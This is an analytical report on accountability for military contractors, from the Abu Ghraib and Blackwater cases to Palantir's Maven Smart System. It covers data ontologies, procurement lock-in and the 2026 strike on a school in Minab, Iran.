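CACI's site manager, Dan Porvaznik, testified that he observed interrogations, reviewed plans and reports, and would have stopped any abuse he saw as part of "quality control". This helped persuade the appeal judges that a jury could reasonably find the company had kept control. CACI had a fair complaint about secrecy, since the government withheld the interrogators' names and they testified by telephone under pseudonyms. All nine interrogators and interpreters who had dealt with the plaintiffs denied the abuse.

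The first jury deadlocked in 2024. That November, a second jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded each man $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict 2–1 in March 2026.

The plaintiffs had by then dropped their state-law claims and relied only on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts for violations of the law of nations. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under the statute. The ruling left at most three offences known in the eighteenth century: violating safe conducts, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. On 28 August the same Fourth Circuit panel withdrew its opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The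 plaintiffs had argued that their claims resembled piracy, which Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, concurring, called a workaround the Supreme Court had foreclosed. In his March dissent, he had written that the question was the court's jurisdiction, not whether the atrocities happened. On 30 November the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from their lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights.

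The state-law claims that the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs gave up now look more promising. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a nearly identical suit against CACI and Titan, holding that state law could not apply to contractors who took part in combat activities under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, had failed to supervise an Afghan employee, who built a bomb on the base and killed five people in 2016. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued for negligence. The Court voted six to three to allow such suits where the military neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs could in principle file again, but time limits probably bar state claims about events in 2003.

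### The shooting in Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded near a place in Baghdad where an American official was meeting Iraqis. Nineteen guards from Blackwater, a private security company, drove out in four armoured vehicles to support the official's return. According to the federal appeals court in Washington, in *United States v. Slatten* (2017), their team leader took the convoy into Nisour Square against an order from Blackwater's own command. The guards stopped the traffic and opened fire with machine guns and grenade launchers. A medical student driving a white Kia with his mother beside him was among the first to die.

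The Iraqi government counted 17 dead, and American prosecutors charged the guards over 14 of the deaths. The guards said they had feared a car bomb and had come under fire. American soldiers who reached the square soon afterwards found no evidence that anyone had shot at the guards.

The Blackwater guards at Nisour Square were not in the military chain of command. Their company worked for the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security, and the security officer at the Baghdad embassy oversaw its teams. He answered to the ambassador, the ambassador to the secretary of state, and the secretary to the president. General David Petraeus, who commanded the American forces in Iraq, had no authority over the convoy, though it was driving through a city his troops were trying to secure. Civilians were formally in charge at every step, but the only people supervising the guards in the square were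 other Blackwater employees.

It was also unclear which court could try the contractors. A 2004 order by the American occupation authority had shielded them from Iraqi courts for acts under their contracts. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 let federal courts try Pentagon contractors for serious crimes abroad. After Abu Ghraib, Congress extended it to other agencies' contractors, but only where their work related to "supporting the mission of the Department of Defense". The Nisour Square guards argued that protecting diplomats did not meet this condition. The appeals court disagreed in 2017, partly because the guards freed soldiers who would otherwise have had to do the work.

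Prosecutors charged five guards in 2008, and a sixth pleaded guilty. A judge dismissed the case a year later because the prosecution had used statements that the State Department had compelled the guards to make. An appeals court revived it in 2011. Prosecutors dropped the charges against one man, and in 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter. Slatten received a life sentence and the others 30 years each. In 2017 the appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten and found the 30-year terms unconstitutionally harsh, because the sentencing rule punished the men for using machine guns that the government had given them. Slatten again received a life sentence, and the others received between 12 and 15 years. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

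### What Congress and the agencies changed

A 1998 American statute bars companies from inherently governmental functions, which it defines as those so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. The federal purchasing rules list examples, including the command of military forces and the direction and control of intelligence operations. CACI cited the second example in its appeal to show that its contract had properly left control with the Army. The restriction was therefore in force at Abu Ghraib, but it governed what the contract could assign and did not ensure that an officer was supervising the cellblock at night.

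In 2009 Congress barred contractors from interrogating military detainees unless the secretary of defense waived the ban. White House guidance in 2011 classified combat, and security work likely to turn into combat, as inherently governmental. Agencies could still hire guards for diplomats.

Since 2006, military law has also allowed courts-martial to try civilians who serve with or accompany the armed forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation, such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army used this power to try Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter who stabbed a colleague in Iraq in 2008. Bills that would clearly put every agency's contractors under civilian criminal law have repeatedly stalled in Congress.

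After Nisour Square, the State Department put its own agents and cameras in Blackwater's convoys and began recording their radio traffic. Congress then told the Pentagon to write rules for all private security companies in combat zones. Companies now have to register their guards and report when a guard fires a weapon or when someone dies or is injured, so agencies no longer have to depend on a journalist or a survivor to learn of a shooting.

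### Why governments hire contractors, and who gains control

The case for contracting is largely practical. A company can recruit interrogators or bodyguards in weeks, while an army needs years to train them. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that private guards in Iraq cost about as much as a comparable military unit, but the government could stop paying them when the war ended. Blackwater's supporters also pointed out that no diplomat had died under its protection. The State Department renewed the company's contract in April 2008, while the FBI was still investigating the Nisour Square shooting, and a senior official said the department could not operate in Iraq without private guards. That need is a strong argument for hiring them, but it also shows why a company may not fear losing its contract.

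Using contractors is also politically easier than sending troops. Contractors did not count towards the ceilings that presidents set on troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army sent helicopter units to Afghanistan without their own mechanics and hired civilians to do the maintenance. Deborah Avant, a political scientist, argued in *The Market for Force* (2005) that hiring private force shifts power from legislatures to the executive officials who write the contracts. In *Private Security and Democracy* (2010), she and Lee Sigelman found that the public heard much less about contractors in Iraq than about troops but cared about their deaths to a similar degree, so the political advantage of using contractors seems to have depended on people not knowing about them.

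Contractors can nevertheless give civilian leaders other options when they disagree with their generals. In 2017, when commanders wanted more troops for Afghanistan, two of President Trump's advisers asked Erik Prince, Blackwater's founder, and Stephen Feinberg, whose investment firm owned the military contractor DynCorp, for plans that relied on contractors instead. The defense secretary, Jim Mattis, declined to adopt them, and Trump sent more troops. Feinberg later became deputy secretary of defense. Adopting such a plan would have made the president less dependent on his officers, but it would have left Congress without a confirmed commander to question about the war and given the president a new agent he could not court-martial.

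### Which of these rules apply to a software company

Lawmakers wrote the rules on military contractors for people who carry weapons or question prisoners, but a company whose program recommends a target may have no staff in the country where the strike takes place.

| Rule | Interrogator or armed guard abroad | Software staff in the United States | Company engineer with a unit abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
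| Inherently governmental functions | Forbids combat and, without a waiver, interrogation | Permits software that proposes options | Permits technical help, forbids directing troops |
| Civilian criminal law for contractors abroad | Applies to serious crimes | Does not apply, though ordinary criminal law does | Applies to serious crimes |
| Military law | Can apply in a contingency operation | Does not apply | Can apply in a contingency operation |
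| Reporting rules for security companies | Cover shootings, deaths and injuries | Do not cover a wrong recommendation | Do not cover a wrong recommendation |

The 2011 guidance let contractors develop options as long as an official could override them, which describes a decision-support system almost exactly. It also warned agencies against letting a contractor's work come so close to the final product that it pre-empted the official's decision. An officer who approves a list of targets after a few seconds on each could fall within that warning. But agencies apply the test when they plan a contract, before they can know how quickly officers will approve targets during a war.

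Criminal law is a poor fit for a different reason. The Abu Ghraib jury found that there had been an agreement to abuse prisoners, and the Nisour Square jury convicted men who had fired their weapons. An engineer who trains a model on outdated maps has not agreed to commit a crime, and that kind of carelessness would rarely be a crime in itself.

Negligence suits are the likelier route since *Hencely*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, read the government contractor defence as protecting a company only when the government directed the specific thing at issue. He repeated an old example in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its design. The manufacturer can meet the contract and still owe the ordinary duty of care. The U.S. Supreme Court also kept *Boyle*'s exception for stock models, so a supplier of off-the-shelf software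 would struggle to claim the defence.

The ruling also fits poorly with *Koohi*, which protected the makers of Aegis without asking what the Navy had approved. But *Hencely* still bars suits over conduct that courts can fairly treat as the military's own, and a supplier will argue that a strike qualifies because an officer ordered it. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the ruling would expose combat decisions to judges and state law. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) points out.

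Some suppliers do send staff into the field. Manufacturers have long posted technicians with units to keep complex weapons working, and Palantir, whose software the Pentagon uses in targeting, calls its version of the job "forward deployed engineer". An engineer who adjusts a model while officers are using it faces more legal risk than a colleague at headquarters, because both military and civilian criminal law can apply to him. His presence may also affect the company's liability. In the CACI case, a manager's account of watching the work and checking its quality became evidence that the company shared control of it.

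## Project Maven: from Google to Palantir

Palantir's engineers became involved in American targeting through Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring commercial artificial intelligence to its forces. The project's first job was to sort video from drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, which had filmed far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that people in his line of work spent about 97 per cent of their time getting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

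In most Pentagon programmes, each organisation finishes its part before handing the work to the next. Maven's managers instead copied the commercial practice of working on all the stages at once, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described. They repeatedly labelled images, trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples), gave prototypes to users and changed the software in response. This probably produces better software sooner, but it leaves no finished design for an official to approve, and the *Boyle* defence depends on such approval.

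### Google's withdrawal and the end of the company bans

Google was the main early partner. Thousands of its employees protested, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the public debate focused far more on the dangers of automated warfare than on whether the state should outsource such work at all. Palantir soon took over. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had helped start Palantir after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the idea that software for catching fraud might also catch terrorists. Microsoft, Amazon and a smaller firm, Clarifai, also worked on Maven.

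Google's refusal seems to have done the Pentagon little harm. The project was a year old, few units depended on it, and other companies wanted the work. The protesters changed what Google did but not what the military did. Civilian control requires roughly that a supplier that objects to a policy may decline the work, and that the elected government can still go ahead.

A week after the announcement, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breached international norms. They left room for other military work, and in 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026). *The Business of Military AI* is a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that wants tighter rules on military AI. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare"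 uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words and kept a narrower rule against using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI amid growing international competition.

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI won awards worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses for their models. Google and OpenAI have since also agreed to supply models for classified networks. Having more companies willing to sell has given the Pentagon somewhat more leverage over suppliers of language models, though replacing a model already in use has proved slow. The Pentagon has not gained the same leverage over Palantir, which still builds the platform into which the models fit.

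### From pilot project to program of record

Project Maven is a government programme with many strands, including the software that recognises objects in images. Palantir is the main builder of the Maven Smart System, the platform on which officers see the results. People often call both "Maven".

In 2022 the Biden administration split the project between two agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps, took the computer vision, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the platform's licences. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes a Palantir statement that Maven became a program of record at the geospatial agency in 2023, meaning it had its own place in the defence budget. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered the department to give the Smart System the same status by the end of the fiscal year in September, and moved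 oversight of it to the digital office. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that he promised "stable funding" in his memo and that every combatant command was already using the system.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. It had about 50,000 by January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had increased demand, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

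A budget line lets Congress vote on funding for the Smart System, which it cannot do when different commands buy licences separately. The Pentagon's request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the system and a companion platform, the Joint Fires Network. Program-of-record status also makes the system harder to drop, because officers and officials plan around money they expect every year.

### From sensor to strike

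The Smart System first collects data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions and supplies of American units. Toh and Mullins also list commercial data brokers and the open web. Many military sensors use their own formats, so the platform has to translate their data before using it.

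Computer-vision models then search the images for objects such as vehicles, and a yellow box appears on the screen around each one they find. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. To teach the models what to look for, the geospatial agency has hired the company Enabled Intelligence to label training images under a contract worth up to $708 million.

The platform puts these detections on one map with all the other data. If a drone camera picks up a truck at the place an intercepted phone call came from, the analyst sees both together and can select the truck as a proposed target. Before, she might have compared printouts from terminals in different rooms.

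Next, an algorithm proposes aircraft and other weapons that could attack the truck, and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Toh and Ayoub compare the Pentagon's wider plan for connecting sensors to weapons with Uber, whose software matches drivers to passengers. A user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Commanders and operators are supposed to verify a target for themselves before approving it. Language models, added later, let users ask about the map in ordinary English and get suggestions for what to do.

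People therefore intervene at least twice, when an analyst checks a label and when an officer approves a strike. Both checks deal with what the software has found. An analyst can delete a wrong label, but she has nothing to check when the software misses a target. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven's target recognition correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions, against 84 per cent for soldiers, and 30 per cent of the time in snow. These figures are more than two years old, and CSIS says the platform has improved dramatically since, though it does not give a newer accuracy rate.

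### What Palantir owns and what the government licenses

Toh and Mullins say that Palantir owns the Smart System and licenses it to the American military and its allies, although taxpayers paid for its development. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that a Marine Corps message from October 2026 instead describes the system as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the department.

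"Government-owned, contractor-operated" is an old phrase for arrangements such as munitions plants, where the state owns the factory and a company runs it. Software is harder to divide up. It includes the records, the connections that bring them in, the copy installed on military networks, and the underlying program, which Palantir also adapts for other customers. The Marines' claim to own the data and interfaces is plausible. Their claim to own the whole platform is harder to accept, because in August 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence to use it, which an owner would not need, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025). Palantir's own documents, which CSIS reviewed, also describe the system as "powered by the Palantir Platform". Most likely, the government owns the data and Palantir owns most of the software.

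The licence gave an account to every Marine in the listed units who had access to the military's secret-level network. In October 2026 the Corps widened it, and a source told Vincent that it now covers unclassified and top-secret versions too. The data stay on government-approved networks, and the military could in principle take its records to another supplier. But it would probably have to rebuild many of the links between those records, which show, for example, which unit a truck belongs to and which brigade that unit is part of.

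Owning the data also doesn't let officials inspect how the program handles them. Toh and Ayoub want the department to negotiate rights to audit commercial systems properly. They cite a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying from technology firms. The review found that contractors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked when answering the unit's questions on responsible AI. The department lacked the staff and tools to check, and relied on suppliers "to self-monitor". The review covered AI suppliers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Palantir.

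### How a category becomes a ranked target

A command platform's ontology is its list of the kinds of thing that exist, the fields that describe each kind, and the ways they can be related. A facility might have fields for its type, location and status. An officer can search and sort by any field. If nobody created a field for something, she can't ask the platform about it, and most people won't notice that the field is missing.

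Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, imagines officers planning a strike on a building that a database lists as a military facility but that has since become an elementary school. The definition of "military facility" is sound, but the record is out of date. Maven's formulas are not public, so the case can be worked through with invented rules and numbers.

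An analyst records a building as a barracks in 2019. The army later moves out, and a school moves in. To tell whether a facility is in use, the platform's designers classify it as "active" if cameras have seen vehicles of any kind there on at least ten of the last thirty days. School buses come every weekday, so the barracks record is now marked "active".

The platform then scores each site out of ten for military value (V), activity (A) and ease of attack (E), and combines them:

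*score = 0.5 × V + 0.3 × A + 0.2 × E*

| Site | V | A | E | Score | Score if V halves after a year without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former barracks, now a school | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Working arms depot, checked last month | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The school ranks first on the list, partly because children arrive there every day. The depot ranks lower because its trucks move at night under cover. The officer sees the school listed as an active military facility with a score of 8.5, which is correct by the platform's definitions. She can't check when anyone last confirmed what the building is, because the designers didn't include a date.

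Adding a date to a record helps only if the date affects how the record is used. In the last column, the platform halves a site's military value when nobody has checked its record for a year. The school's score drops to 6.5, which still puts it second, a tenth of a point behind the depot, and in a busy week officers may well strike both. Kamien proposes a stricter rule, under which each record would have an expiry date, after which nobody could use it for an operation until someone had verified it again. Verifying records takes staff, and commanders would press for exceptions during a fast campaign.

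A field such as "military-age male" is also misleading. Software could estimate a person's sex and rough age from video, but a man is a lawful target only if he belongs to an armed force or is taking part in the fighting, and his age is poor evidence of either. If the ontology has a field for the estimate and none for "civilian" or "unknown", a search for groups of military-age males near a weapons store will return farmers and fighters alike.

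### The argument for military ownership of the definitions

Kamien argues that the American military has given up the power to define its own terms through a series of harmless-looking licences. Suppliers own the definitions of "threat" or "readiness" and can change them without notice. Once a platform flags something as a threat, the label goes into briefings, and commanders treat it as if it came from doctrine. In his experience, most senior leaders assume that it did, and few have seen the platform's ontology or know who wrote it. Often it was software engineers with no training in the region or the kind of operation.

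In his example, an analyst watches an adversary move its forces. The platform's warning threshold came from a different adversary in a different region, so the screen shows green. The analyst, who knows the country, thinks it should be amber. Because the supplier keeps the categories private, she cannot show her commander exactly where the platform's assumptions differ from her judgement.

The law already requires major weapons programmes to use modular designs with open standards, so that parts from different companies fit together. Kamien objects that these rules cover how two systems exchange a message but not what its words mean. He also worries that AI coding tools may merge two categories that officers treat differently while tidying up a program. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress created a process for governing ontologies under the department's chief data officer, but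 it doesn't yet cover the command platforms that most need it. Kamien wants a joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars to approve definitions and log every change so that it can be reversed.

He discloses that he runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming services to national security clients. He doesn't name a case in which a supplier changed a definition and a commander decided differently as a result. That may be because such a change would be nearly invisible from outside, but the argument still rests on what suppliers are able to do.

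Officers wouldn't find the work easy if they took it over. In the 2010s a pilot project, the Joint Doctrine Ontology, translated official military definitions into a form computers can use. It showed that the translation was possible, but also that doctrine is deliberately loose so that people can interpret it, while software needs one exact meaning. At present, an engineer at the supplier usually chooses that meaning.

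Yilma Makonnen, who developed the idea of epistemic delegation in Small Wars Journal, draws on Palantir's work in Ukraine to describe how a platform filters information and then highlights some of it. Outsiders can't see how it does either, and users come to depend on it so much that removing it would hurt them in battle. Owning the ontology would solve only part of this problem, because a military could write every definition itself and still leave the supplier to decide how much weight a radar return gets against a drone image, or which target appears first.

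Makonnen argues that a platform can give a commander a much clearer view of the battlefield while a legislator or auditor finds it harder to learn how that view came about. He accepts that the same platform might keep better records than the scattered processes it replaced, but argues that these records will help only if the military preserves them and writes down who reviewed a recommendation, who had the power to override it and who disagreed.

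### The reply that commanders configure and approve

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that officers do much to shape the system themselves. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that operational units rebuild the process they receive to improve it. The Marine Corps tells its units to refine the data connections, displays and interfaces as they adopt the system. One of Palantir's tools lets users build functions without writing code, and the government's geospatial agency produces computer-vision models for Maven. Boards in programme offices control changes to their software, and an officer with the authority to refuse still approves every strike.

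This is a good answer to the fear that a company is secretly directing the war, though there is no evidence of that in Maven's case. It is a weaker answer to the less visible problem. Marines configure the system with help from field representatives, and Palantir can send its own trainers, but they can adjust only what the platform lets them adjust, and approval still covers only what is on the screen. Local changes can also make definitions less consistent. If three commands each set their own threshold for an "active" facility, the word will have three meanings in Washington, and, as Kamien says of "readiness", no single programme office is responsible for reconciling them.

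It also matters which officials decide. If a colonel's staff chose the ten-day rule in the example above, the military would control the definition, but no elected or appointed civilian would have seen it. A rule that determines which buildings go on a target list is more like a rule of engagement than a display setting. The president and the secretary of defense set the rules of engagement, so they or their appointees should at least know that such definitions exist.

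### Contracts and lock-in

A Pentagon contract usually has a ceiling, which is the most the government may spend, and a smaller obligated amount, which is what it has legally committed so far. Toh and Ayoub collected both figures for Palantir's main contracts up to early 2026.

| Contract | Start | Obligated ($ million) | Ceiling ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for Gotham, an older Palantir targeting product, for special operations | December 2016 | 276 | 278 |
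| Army data platform, Vantage | December 2019 | 550 | 571 |
| Data sharing with other agencies and allies | December 2019 | 73 | 484 |
| Maven Smart System development | June 2024 | 293 | 1,275 |
| Maven access for the armed services | September 2024 | 71 | 100 |
| Army-wide agreement, including Maven licences | July 2025 | 71 | 10,000 |

The $10 billion in the headlines is therefore the most the Army may spend under the contract, and it had committed less than one per cent of that. The agreement replaced 75 separate contracts and runs for ten years. Spending has nearly reached the ceiling on two of the three oldest contracts in the table but is far below it on the third, so ceilings don't predict spending very well. Maven's ceiling has risen quickly, though. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the five-year deal was to serve thousands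 of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly three times the original figure.

Palantir remains small for the industry. Its defence revenue was $15 million in 2011 and $903 million in fiscal year 2025, when Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion. Its influence comes from its product's position between the sensors and the people who give orders.

Officials also know less about what the software costs to make than they do for many weapons. The Pentagon bought the Maven licences as a "commercial item", a category that frees a supplier from certifying its costs because competition supposedly keeps prices fair. Palantir does sell similar analysis software to companies for managing supply chains. Toh and Ayoub object that ordinary customers don't need software that handles classified data, so the prices they pay are a poor guide.

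Several developments point to lock-in. Maven has replaced other systems, so units that leave it may have nothing to go back to. In July 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* listed Maven among the shared platforms that units should use in place of "individualized or redundant solutions". Sharing platforms saves money but leaves fewer Marines with experience of anything else. Rival suppliers have also become Palantir's customers or partners. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI rely on Palantir for key components, and Anthropic's models reached the military partly through Palantir.

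An Army memo from September 2025 suggests what dependence could look like. It described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system, separate from Maven, that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others had built. The Army could not control what users saw or did, and the memo called the system a "black box". The Army says the companies and its own staff dealt with the problems at once. The speed of the repair could equally show that the Army had kept some leverage.

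In the terms of Feaver's model, the threat of losing the contract is now weaker. The Pentagon replaced Google quickly in 2018, when Maven was a pilot for reading drone video. Nobody has tried to replace Palantir now that 100,000 people use its platform and every combatant command plans operations on it. Lock-in is limited by the fact that most of the Maven money remains uncommitted, other companies' software can feed detections into the platform, and Palantir says it works with many language models. But these facts mostly make it easier to replace the parts around Palantir.

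### The Pentagon's case for one platform

Pentagon officials argue that the old arrangement was much worse. Stanley said in March 2026 that finding a target, choosing a response and carrying it out used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. By September he put the number at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The exact count matters less than the manual transfers, each of which took time and could introduce a wrong coordinate.

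The best-known measurement comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Researchers at Georgetown University found that about twenty people using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than two thousand staff and which many consider the most efficient in American history. CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024), a page from the Georgetown centre that published the study, summarises the result as equal efficiency with two thousand fewer people. That is a large saving, even allowing for the difference between an exercise and a war. However, a cell can process targets efficiently while some of them are wrong, and one with a hundredth of the staff has far fewer people who might notice the errors.

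Stanley told a Washington conference that the department now uses the platform for logistics, unit readiness and budget data as well as targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He said the war with Iran had shown that the Pentagon needed a better view of its own munitions stocks. Maven may help civilian control in this respect, because a secretary who can see how many missiles are left without waiting for each service to report is in a stronger position with his generals.

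The critics' alternative has some of the same problems. Before Maven, the military already relied on contractors' software, spread over systems that could barely exchange data and that each used their own categories. Nobody governed those categories for the whole force either. A single platform at least gives an inspector one place to look and allows an error to be corrected for everyone at once, though an error in it also affects everyone.

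Much therefore depends on whether anyone is assigned to inspect it. The government has a programme director for the Smart System, Colonel Melissa Solsbury, but her official biography, CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, describes her job as helping the services to expand and integrate it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its larger plan for connected command systems and no concrete goals for judging progress. In November 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the digital office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office and its website redesigned. Outside experts were asking the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to provide.

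## The Iran war and the strike on the school in Minab

Maven had its first test in a large war on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Their forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets hit after a month at 13,000.

American officials acknowledged using AI but gave few details about how. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "advanced AI tools" helped leaders "cut through the noise". Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

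Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model that worked inside Maven. Its maker, Anthropic, was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon that week. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated earlier reports that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true if Claude mostly selected and ranked sites already in military databases.

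Officials also said people still approved every target, according to Newser. That assurance means little without figures for how many people reviewed the proposed targets, how long they had and what share they rejected.

### The morning of 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school building had once been part of the base. According to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

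Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) draws on video, satellite images and interviews with people in contact with the families. When news arrived that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the school's staff phoned parents to collect their children. Iranian authorities reported strikes in the area from about 10:45. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that satellite images showed at least six hits inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school, though nobody has established how many missiles struck the school. Just Security, a legal journal, identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war.

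Doctors at the local hospital counted at least 108 bodies that evening and thought the true toll was higher. Iranian state media soon settled on 168 dead. Some Western reports took this to mean 168 children plus 14 teachers, but the best independent count, by the London group Airwars, puts the total between 157 and 168, including adults. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 people by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. The count took months because Iran had shut down the internet, kept most foreign journalists out and published no list of names.

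### How a school stayed on a target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the American database of potential targets. Officers at Central Command used outdated information from the agency to draw up the coordinates for the strike, according to two people briefed on the preliminary findings and quoted by CNN (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). One reason the record was so old, according to The New York Times, is that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

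In 2019 a government analyst flagged that the site no longer looked like a naval facility. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that the analyst's note was stored in a tool with no link to the target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, adds that a separate surveillance tool also detected changes at the site and that this information never reached the database either.

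In the weeks before the war, senior commanders bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted users to recheck old intelligence, according to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the opening of the war. Analysts had not managed to update every record before the bombing began.

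A no-strike list, which names protected sites such as schools and hospitals, might still have revealed the error. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut the size of the office.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Satellite images show that the school was separated from the base, and missile fragments and video point to an American weapon. Several news organisations, each relying on officials, have reported the analyst's 2019 warning. The account of the bypassed alerts comes only from CNN's three anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed it nor published evidence against it.

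A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council reached a harsher conclusion. It found that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", so the missile had not gone astray. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission saw reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. An outdated record would explain why someone aimed at the building, but the mission called the school "clearly identifiable", which implies that the attackers should have known what it was. The mission's findings are not binding.

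### Whether the software contributed

Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on a mixture of old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The evidence for over-reliance on AI is the thinnest. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That fits the reporting about the database, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. The system's logs, which are not public, could settle the matter by showing whether Maven displayed the age of the school's record and whether its ranking moved the site onto the first day's list.

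Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). If he does not know, a congressional committee that summoned him could learn little from him about Claude's role. The Pentagon's investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the mistake, according to The New York Times, but the Pentagon has not published their findings.

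The law professor Rebecca Crootof thinks the focus on AI draws too much blame away from the department. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), she compares the Minab strike with the 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the August 2021 Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians. The 2015 strike happened two years before Project Maven began, so the military can make such errors without AI.

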